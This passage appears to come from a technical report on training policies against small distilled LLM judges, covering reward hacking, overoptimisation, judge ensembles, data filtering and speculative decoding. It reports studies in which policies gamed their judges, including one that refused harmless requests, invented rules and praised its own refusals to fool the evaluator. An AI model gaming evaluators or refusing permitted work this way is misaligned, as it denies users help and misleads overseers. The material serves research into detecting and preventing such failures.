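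Here r is the answer's score and the sum runs over the scores r′ of all the answers with lower grades. When only one answer has a lower grade, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. When several do, it compares the answer with all of them at once. If a superior answer scores 0.8, an average one 0.5 and a bad one 0.2, the loss is 0.83 for the superior answer and 0.55 for the average one.

The developers compared this loss with a version that learned from each answer separately. Human annotators rated 40.7% of explanations as high quality when the policy had trained with the list-based loss, and 37.6% with the separate version. The previous system scored 36.0%, so the overall relative improvement was 13%. The report's introduction gives 77.6%, which its results do not support. The new system also changed how it prompted the models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward model, but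 the comparison between the two losses is more direct.

The reward model started from the judge's weights, so it has roughly as many parameters as one of the evaluators. It saves computation by replacing several rounds of written evaluation with one reading. The developers hope to repeat the cycle without new human labels, using the judge to grade each improved policy's output and retraining the reward model on the grades. The judge's accuracy limits how far they can take this. It agreed with human annotators only 70% of the time on whether an explanation was better, so a person would have changed many of the grades that the reward model learns from.

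## What happens when a model is trained against a distilled judge

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers written before any model has trained against that judge. Reinforcement learning then changes the answers the judge scores. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy learns to write more of it, so a mistake too rare to affect the test can end up affecting most of the answers in the training run.

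Suppose a small judge agrees with its reference judge on 99% of ordinary answers and gives full marks to a bad answer in the other 1%. If GRPO samples a group of 16 answers for each question, about 15% of groups contain at least one of these overrated answers, and training usually makes such answers more likely. By the time they make up 5% of the policy's output, 56% of groups contain one. Underrating good answers does less damage, because training makes those answers rarer and the judge then repeats the mistake less often.

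Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics. The judge that decided whether an answer met each criterion was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger open-weight model from OpenAI, in others. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the policy had just begun to get credit for and counted how many of these credits all three frontier models on a panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

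| Training judge | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | New credits the panel rejected, medical | New credits the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% medical, 75.8% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% on both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel considered about two-thirds of the policy's new rewards wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

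In 36% of more than 53,000 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a point that was only loosely related. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. The stronger judge therefore seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

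### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the small models and used the large one to measure how good the policies' answers were.

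They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, the gain in true quality R was close to:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

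Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both are fitted to the measurements separately for each method.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where its slope, α − β − β × ln d, is zero. This happens when ln d = α/β − 1, and the gain there is β × d. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, then ln d is 1.5 and d is 4.48, so the peak gain is 0.4 × 4.48, or 1.79.

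| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

At a distance of 12.18, the model is no better than it was before training. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. Some of a reward model's error is random noise, unrelated to quality. If noise and quality vary equally across answers, only half of any rise in the score is a real improvement, but quality still goes up. This noise therefore can't explain a fall in quality, which they think happens mostly because the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep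 rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. If β in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak gain rises from 1.79 to 3.09 and comes at a distance of 10.3. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use its formulas to work out how many of a teacher's judgements to collect.

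The curves have held up in some other settings. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. But Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for policies capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

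### Training against copies of gpt-oss-120b

In March 2026, Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which repeats the 2022 design with modern judges. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of its judgements.

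They trained two kinds of judge. The score-only judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, learned to write out gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before giving a score. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell with the square of the difference between their score and the reference judge's. This stage mainly fixed malformed output, which had affected 5% to 10% of their judgements.

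Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The policies were trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on about 117,000 prompts that had not been used to train the judges. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to another 1,000 prompts.

The trained judges scored well on a fixed test of 738 examples. Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. It is similar to kappa but treats a large difference between two scores as worse than a small one. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter score-only judge reached 87.8, up from 41.7 before training. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 85.9 and 89.3.

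Every policy trained with a score-only judge still ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were training with, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and collapsed later, consistent with the 2022 curves, but even the largest judge did not prevent the collapse.

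The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to avoid the problem. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### What separated the judges that seemed to work

The reasoning judges differed from the others in several ways, so Liu and colleagues ran further experiments to find out which difference mattered. They trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, so these judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores but not from its reasoning. They gave a score-only judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt. They also trained judges on shorter versions of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

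| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 4B, reasoning without copying | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.34 | High |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 85.99 | Better than with 43 tokens, lower than with 980 |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking |
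| 8B, reasoning without copying | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |

Agreement on the fixed test barely predicted these results. Among the 4-billion-parameter judges, one with agreement of 85.94 appeared to succeed and one with 85.10 failed, a gap few developers would act on. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.72, also failed. Rubrics had raised its agreement by about two points without making it a safer reward.

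The results depended much more on whether the judge had learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning, and on how much reasoning there was. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge's reasoning must be supervised as well as its verdicts. Size also mattered. Policies trained against a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters hacked the reward less severely than those trained against a score-only judge of the same size, but they still got worse as training went on. Using an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the judge, with no training on gpt-oss-120b's judgements, produced only a small improvement.

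### When the reference judge is fooled too

The researchers then read the successful policies' outputs. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had largely stopped answering its users. It refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and followed each refusal with text aimed at the judge. In this text, it made up rules that made the refusal look correct, then praised the refusal for following them. It did this consistently across the 100 outputs the researchers checked by hand.

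Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the reference judge's instructions to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate it, after seeing similar behaviour in early trials. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this tactic, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The same policy also did well at creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on a set of harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This second policy had learned to add requirements of its own that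 its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

On benchmark scores alone, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 had caught up with the leading reasoning models of early 2025. The reference judge's scores rose fastest at the point where the answers had become useless. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues can only suggest that the starting models explain the difference. So this outcome isn't inevitable, but it shows that a weak policy can learn to fool much stronger judges. Gao and colleagues thought this kind of manipulation could stop their curves from holding.

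These results also suggest that the reasoning judges may have appeared to succeed because they share gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses. A score-only judge has weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b doesn't, so when a policy exploits them, gpt-oss-120b gives it low scores and the developer can see that something is wrong. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b is probably open to many of the same tricks. A policy that exploits the judge would then get high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, and the failure would look like progress. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it would account for both the failure of the judges trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and the high scores for bad answers.

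If the explanation is right, making a student more faithful to its teacher can make reward hacking harder to detect. Either way, a developer can't rely on the teacher alone to check a policy trained with its student, because the teacher can reveal only the student's errors that it doesn't share. Arena-Hard was similarly a weak second check because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, and related models often share errors.

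### Limiting how far the policy moves

The most common precaution is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. It did not help in either study. With the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge and the Llama policy, Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 and saw similar reward hacking with all of them. Gao and colleagues found that at any given distance from the starting policy, true quality was the same with or without a penalty. In their experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although they cautioned that this could depend on other settings.

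Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. In the worked example, stopping at a distance of 4.48 keeps the whole gain of 1.79. DeepSeek did a rough version of this by using preference rewards only at the end of DeepSeek-R1's training. But the training judge's score can't show where the gain peaks, because the score keeps rising after that point.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The software then measures how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the reward was still rising. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where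 the panel of frontier models scored the policy highest.

But the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so this method can't detect a fault in the rubrics. In the same study, judges that followed the rubrics preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model, while strong judges without the rubrics preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete than the original's, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which encouraged the policy to make more claims.

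### Larger judges and groups of judges

A larger or better judge usually helps. It delayed reward hacking in both Gao's and Liu's experiments, and in the Scale AI study it stopped the share of wrong credits from growing. But it costs more to run, and it doesn't always help, as Xie and colleagues found with their larger probes.

Another approach is to average the scores of several judges, so that an answer can't succeed by exploiting only one of them. Early work such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this reduces reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that some kinds of reward hacking remain, because every reward model in the group makes similar errors. Groups worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Small judges distilled from one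 teacher are likely to make similar errors too, especially if they also start from the same base model.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much a group of judges is worth. If J judges have errors of equal size, and the average correlation between the errors of any two judges is ρ, then averaging their scores reduces error as much as this number of independent judges would:

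Effective number of judges = J / ( 1 + (J − 1) × ρ )

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce error only as much as 1.7 independent judges would. Ten are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2. Using five such judges instead of one reduces the typical error by 23%, compared with 55% if their errors were independent.

The remaining error matters more as the policy produces more answers to choose from. Afrin and Shihab show that, for the best of K answers, the average score overstates the winner's quality, in expectation, by at most √(2 × ln K) times a measure of the spread of the group's error. The limit is 2.4 times the spread for 16 answers and 3.7 times for 1,000. The bound assumes that extreme errors are rare and stay rare as the search continues. Reinforcement learning can easily violate the second condition, since it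 keeps moving the policy towards answers the judges haven't seen.

Agreement among the judges doesn't establish that an answer is safe to reward. If three judges all give an answer 8, it could deserve an 8, or it could deserve a 4 and all three judges may have overrated it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can tell these cases apart without further assumptions, so the developer needs some outside measure of quality.

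One stronger judge is not enough to detect an error that all the small judges share, because when it disagrees with them, the mistake could be its own. The recommended check is to compare the small judges with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. Ideally, the measures are of different kinds, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge kept out of training.

### Retraining the judge during the run

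If a judge fails because the policy has moved beyond its training data, the obvious remedy is to label some of the policy's latest answers and train the judge again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gain in quality increases by:

β × d × ln k

In the worked example, four stages would add 0.4 × 4.48 × 1.39, or about 2.5, to the original gain of 1.79. This prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expected the formula to fail for very short stages. The formula also implies that retraining does not reduce random noise in the scores, since each new reward model has noise of its own.

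The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of this to train its model Kimi K2. According to the company, the model served as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, scoring its output against rubrics. According to Aakash Kumar Nain's summary, *Kimi K2*, the developers first fine-tuned the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, the critic ranked the model's answers by comparing them in pairs. The developers kept updating the critic on the model's latest answers to prompts that did have a checkable answer, so its new training signal came from those checks instead of another model's judgments.

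That protects the critic from one source of error, because a policy can't pass an exact check with a persuasive wrong answer. But the checks don't cover open-ended writing, so the method depends on the critic's better judgement on checkable tasks carrying over to writing.

Several papers from 2026 update the reward model much more often. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates it at every training step, using the group of answers the policy has just generated. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small, repeated updates and also gives the reward model information from inside the policy.

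Frequent updates to the judge don't guarantee stable training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and reports that earlier methods of this kind collapsed after a certain number of batches. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but made the final policy worse. The paper's solution was a small change to the policy's update rule. Briefly updating an old judge also worked poorly in tests by Singh and colleagues.

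The source of the new labels matters at least as much as their timing. When the policy was trained against a score-only judge, gpt-oss-120b could recognise its bad answers, so fresh labels from gpt-oss-120b would probably have helped. When the policy was trained against a reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to its useless refusals. Retraining that judge on gpt-oss-120b's latest verdicts would have taught it to score those refusals highly more reliably. Retraining on the teacher's labels can correct a student that has drifted from its teacher, but it doesn't help when the policy has already learned to fool the teacher.

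### Exact checks and human review

Training data usually includes some problems whose answers a program can check, and using those checks alongside a judge's rewards can keep the judge from misdirecting the policy. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) tried this in mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge model read the policy's full solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was sound, and the probabilities of the two words determined the reward. They used this reward for problems without known answers and an exact check for the rest.

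When the judge was strong, its reward alone worked about as well as exact checks, and combining the two worked best. Compared with exact checks alone, the combination improved policies with under a billion parameters by 5 to 10 percentage points and a 6.7-billion-parameter policy by about 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues report that the exact checks made training with the judge's reward more stable.

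This result is much more encouraging than Liu's, but the two are compatible. A mathematical solution gives a policy less room for persuasion than an open-ended answer, and the final tests compared answers with known results, so text aimed at the judge would not have raised the scores. The policies were also small and may not have been able to find such a tactic. Developers can therefore trust a judge's reward more when they can check at least a sample of the results exactly.

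For essays, advice and conversation, someone has to read the answers. In Liu's study, every automatic measure showed the policy improving, but people who read its output discovered that it had stopped doing its task. This kind of review is practical because people need to read only a sample from each checkpoint. If a policy uses a trick in 5% of its answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it uses the trick in 1% of answers, the same chance requires a sample of about 300.

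Reviewing answers at several points during the run is safer than reviewing them once. The policies in Liu's study took 700 to 1,000 steps to find their tactic, so a review at step 500 could easily have missed it. Reviewers should see the user's request and the whole answer, but not the judge's score or explanation, which might persuade them too. A sudden jump in reward is a good reason to read more answers immediately.

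People notice refusals and invented rules more easily than a plausible factual error in a long medical answer, which takes expert knowledge and time to find. Appearances can also mislead them. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

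## How much time and money small models save in training

A small judge that a policy can learn to fool is worth using only if it saves a lot of time or money. The savings depend on how long each part of training takes. A developer first selects the training data, then runs reinforcement learning, in which each step consists of generation, judging and weight updates. Small models can help with selection, generation and judging, but the updates have to run on the policy itself.

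### Selecting the training data

Web text is so plentiful that a developer can't afford to have a large model read all of it. *LittleLearner* (2026), which trains language models on material for young schoolchildren, estimates the cost of labelling every page in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages containing 1.3 trillion tokens. At the prices of Google's Gemini Flash, it would be about $46 million, or about $35 per million tokens. This presumably allows for long instructions and written reasoning on each page.

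The usual solution is to have a large model label a sample and train a small classifier to label the rest. FineWeb-Edu was an early public example. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers trained a linear model on 410,000 of these scores, using each page's embedding as input. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the text, produced here by a small frozen model. On the other 50,000 pages, the linear model's decisions to keep or discard a page had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's.

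Applying the classifier to 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pages, called FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered pages. On ARC, a test of school science, the scores were 57% and 46%. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) later reported smaller gains over unfiltered pages, of 1.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.5% with a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

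*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a more ambitious successor, which labels each page in twelve categories, such as subject, reasoning depth and technical correctness. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled about 105 million pages, and a student with 0.5 billion parameters then labelled 23.6 billion. The student worked 50 times as fast as the teacher, but its size was only part of the reason:

| Model | Instructions and output | Pages per second per GPU | Speed relative to the teacher |
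|---|---|---|---|
| 32B teacher | Full | 1.40 | 1 |
| 32B teacher | No instructions, short output | 6.30 | 4.5 |
| 0.5B student | Full | 5.07 | 3.6 |
| 0.5B student | No instructions, short output | 70.28 | 50 |
| 0.5B student | Labels without generated text | 189.23 | 135 |

The student has about one sixty-fourth of the teacher's parameters, but it was only 3.6 times as fast when its answers were as long as the teacher's. Most of the remaining gain came from cutting the average output from 791 tokens to 51. Training also let the developers drop the instructions, because the student had learned the task. The student was about 11 times as fast as a teacher using the same short format.

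At the speeds in the table, the teacher would have needed about 4.7 million GPU hours to label the whole collection. The student took about 90,000, and the teacher took at least another 21,000 to label its sample. That total, which excludes the student's training, is about a fortieth of the 4.7 million.

The student's average agreement with reference labels from two other large models, measured by a variant of kappa, fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. Agreement on some individual labels changed much more. On randomly chosen pages, agreement about leftover web-page code fell from 0.74 to 0.27, while agreement about technical correctness rose from 0.52 to 0.72. A developer should therefore check agreement on the particular labels a filter will use.

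The datasets selected with these labels were competitive with specialised ones. Models trained on the web-code, science and medical selections did 14.3%, 24.5% and 8.6% better, respectively, than models trained on the best comparable public datasets. Models trained on the mathematics selection did 8.0% worse.

In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) extended this system at Amazon. They added two categories, including timeliness, which separates pages that date quickly from those that stay useful. After training the 0.5-billion-parameter model on the new labels, they built a 73-million-parameter classifier that works from embeddings and handles 50 times as many pages. Another model has to compute the embeddings first, but the developer can reuse them for every new filter. The smaller classifier was 7.5% less accurate overall. The loss was 2.1% for timeliness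 and 17.4% for detailed page type, probably because the embeddings cover only the first 512 tokens of a page.

The Amazon researchers then filtered pages that an ordinary quality score had placed just below the top tier. Compared with unfiltered pages from the same tier, their best filter improved average results by 12.1% on reasoning, 9.5% on coding and 2.0% on knowledge. The filtered pages also beat the unfiltered top tier by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding. These figures seem to be reductions in the model's error when predicting the text of the correct answer, not increases in the number of questions it answered correctly.

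Faster labelling does not correct the teacher's mistakes. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), people using FineWeb-Edu's criteria scored pages 0.77 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 70B did. The researchers picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after a Wikipedia-style rewrite, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### How a draft model speeds up generation

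A large model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this spare capacity by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens. One round works as follows:

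1. The draft model writes k tokens, and the software records the probability q that it gave to each one.
2. The large model reads all k tokens in a single pass and calculates its own probability p for each.
3. The software goes through the tokens in order. It keeps a token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it, then draws a replacement from a corrected set of probabilities. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

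Each round therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens. If every drafted token has the same independent chance a of acceptance, then:

Expected tokens per check = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

If the draft model proposes k = 4 tokens per round and the large model accepts each with probability a = 0.8, a round produces an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) / 0.2, or about 3.4, tokens. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass through the large model, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so generation is 3.4 / 1.2, or about 2.8, times as fast.

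The large model still does more arithmetic in total, because it evaluates five positions to produce an average of 3.4 tokens. This extra work takes little time if the processor would otherwise be waiting for memory, but it can slow generation if the processor is already busy.

The rule for rejections gives each word the same probability as if the large model had written alone. Suppose the draft model gives "so" a probability of 0.8 and "but" 0.2, while the large model gives each 0.5. The draft model proposes "so" 80% of the time, and the software keeps it with probability 0.5/0.8, so the word appears in the text 50% of the time.

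In another 30% of cases, the software rejects "so" and draws a replacement. To do this, it subtracts the draft model's probabilities from the large model's and ignores negative results, which leaves only "but". The draft model also proposes "but" 20% of the time, and the software always keeps it. "But" therefore appears 20% + 30% = 50% of the time, which is the large model's probability.

The same calculation works for any two sets of probabilities. If the policy gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it q, accepted drafts produce that token with probability equal to the smaller of p and q, and replacements for rejected drafts add the rest of p. A bad draft model can therefore slow generation without changing the probabilities of the text. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy is trained on its own samples.

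### Draft models in reinforcement learning

In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on mathematics problems. They trained two policies with GRPO on 32 GPUs, starting one from Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, and the other from Qwen3-8B-Base. The draft model was an EAGLE-3 network, which predicts tokens from the policy's internal activity. The researchers had trained it on the policy's answers to the training questions.

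These are the average times per training step, in seconds:

| Stage | Reasoning model alone | With draft model | Base model alone | With draft model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 133.6 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 56.6 |
| Recalculating token probabilities | 17.9 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| Weight updates | 31.4 | 30.5 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Whole step, including minor stages | 185.3 | 137.4 | 151.2 | 107.5 |

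The draft model made generation 1.5 times as fast for the reasoning model and 1.8 times as fast for the base model. Whole training steps became only 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast, respectively, because the draft model does not speed up the other stages. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose almost identically with and without the draft model, as expected from the method.

Lengthening the drafts from three tokens to five raised the reasoning model's output from 2.77 to 3.23 tokens per check, but made generation slower than with no draft model. A simpler method, which guesses the next tokens by matching recent text against earlier text, produced 2.05 tokens per check and made generation take about twice as long. *BubbleSpec* (2026) explains that drafting and checking both add time to each round, and that draft models help less at the large batch sizes typical of reinforcement learning. The 2.8-fold gain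 in the worked example is therefore optimistic for a busy training system.

An acceptance rate of 0.8 is realistic only for a well-matched draft model. The results with three-token drafts correspond to rates of about 0.76 and 0.88. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average of only 0.54 for a 1-billion-parameter model drafting for one with 7 billion. At that rate, four-token drafts would yield about 2.1 tokens per check. When Iso and colleagues trained the draft model on general conversations instead of mathematics, the reasoning model's speedup in generation fell from 1.53 to 1.19 times.

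A draft model can also go out of date. It learns to imitate the policy at one moment, but every update changes the policy, so the software rejects more of the drafted tokens. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), acceptance falls most when the policy changes quickly, as it does early in training and after large updates.

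Developers can keep the draft model current in several ways. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes retraining it at every iteration on the policy's latest rollouts. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses a copy of the current policy with its weights stored at lower precision, so the draft model needs no separate training. Some systems reuse the policy's earlier answers to the same questions as drafts, but these become less relevant if the policy has changed a lot since it gave them.

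Draft models may not always need retraining during a run. The one in the mathematics runs kept its advantage without updates, even as the base model moved from short answers to long reasoning. Updating it during training raised the generation speedup only from 1.77 to 1.78 times. The draft model trained on general conversations benefited more, rising from 1.51 to 1.63 times. Good initial training helped more than updates in this experiment, although updates could matter more in a longer run if the policy moves further from its starting point.

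### How long judging takes

The mathematics runs needed no judge, because a program could check the answers. On open-ended tasks, judging can take as much hardware as training the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, four machines, each with eight A100 GPUs, trained the policy, and another four ran the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU hours.

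These judges were small compared with a frontier model but about as large as the policies. They could also write up to 4,096 tokens about each answer, twice the policies' limit of 2,048. A small judge that reasons at length can therefore double the hardware a run needs.

Comparing answers in pairs takes longer still. The policy wrote eight answers to each question. Rating them separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they ran no larger experiments with it. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, so this is much less of a problem for small groups. The four answers per question that Xie and colleagues used form only six pairs.

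A judge can save time by not generating text. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter generative judge used 24.98 hours of judging time over a training run. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model used 2.33 hours, 10.7 times less, and trained a better policy. The generative judge has only 4.7 times as many parameters, so size probably doesn't explain the whole saving. The probe reads each criterion and the answer once, while the generative judge also has to write a verdict.

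### From a faster stage to a faster run

If the stages run one after another, the effect of speeding up one of them follows from Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f/s )

If a stage takes a share f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole run becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. For example, if judging takes half the time and becomes 10.7 times as fast, the run becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10.7), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even an instant judge would only double the speed. If judging takes a fifth of the time, the same improvement makes the run only about 1.2 times as fast.

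The formula fits the measured results for draft models well. Generation took 66% of each step for the base model and became 1.77 times as fast. From these figures, the formula predicts an overall speed-up of 1.40, and the measured speed-up was 1.41.

Speeding up two stages of training speeds up the whole run by more than the product of their separate effects. Suppose generation takes 50% of the time, judging 30% and everything else 20%. Making generation 1.8 times as fast makes the run 1.29 times as fast, and making judging 10.7 times as fast makes it 1.37 times as fast. Multiplying these gives 1.77, but doing both makes the run 1.98 times as fast, because once one stage is faster, the other takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

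Running work in parallel changes the calculation. The run by Xie and colleagues took 11 hours 12 minutes with the generative judge and 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe, so the probe made it only 1.26 times as fast. The generative judge's time totalled 24.98 hours, longer than the run, because the software made many calls at once and added up their durations. Putting the measured speed-ups into the formula gives f = 0.23, so judging delayed the run about as much as a stage that took 23% of the time.

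A system can also overlap whole stages, for instance by generating new answers while it judges the previous ones. If the overlap is complete, each step takes as long as its slowest stage. Suppose generation takes 60 seconds, judging 50 and updates 30. If the stages run in sequence, a step takes 140 seconds, and a judge 10.7 times as fast cuts this to about 95. With complete overlap, a step takes 60 seconds with either judge, but the faster one frees hardware that the developer can use elsewhere or stop paying for.

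Draft models also save less time when a system generates answers during the weight updates. Iso and colleagues tested a draft model in such a system. It cut the time that training spent waiting for new answers from 10.4 seconds per step to 0.6 and made steps 1.24 times as fast, compared with 1.35 times for the same kind of policy when generation and updates ran in sequence. Using a simulator, they project that overlap and a draft model together could make training up to 2.5 times as fast for a model with 235 billion parameters. They describe such simulated results as the possible range of gains.

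Other modelling also suggests that larger models benefit more from draft models. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that a draft model with 80% acceptance would raise output by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double it for Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token.

### When a small judge pays for itself

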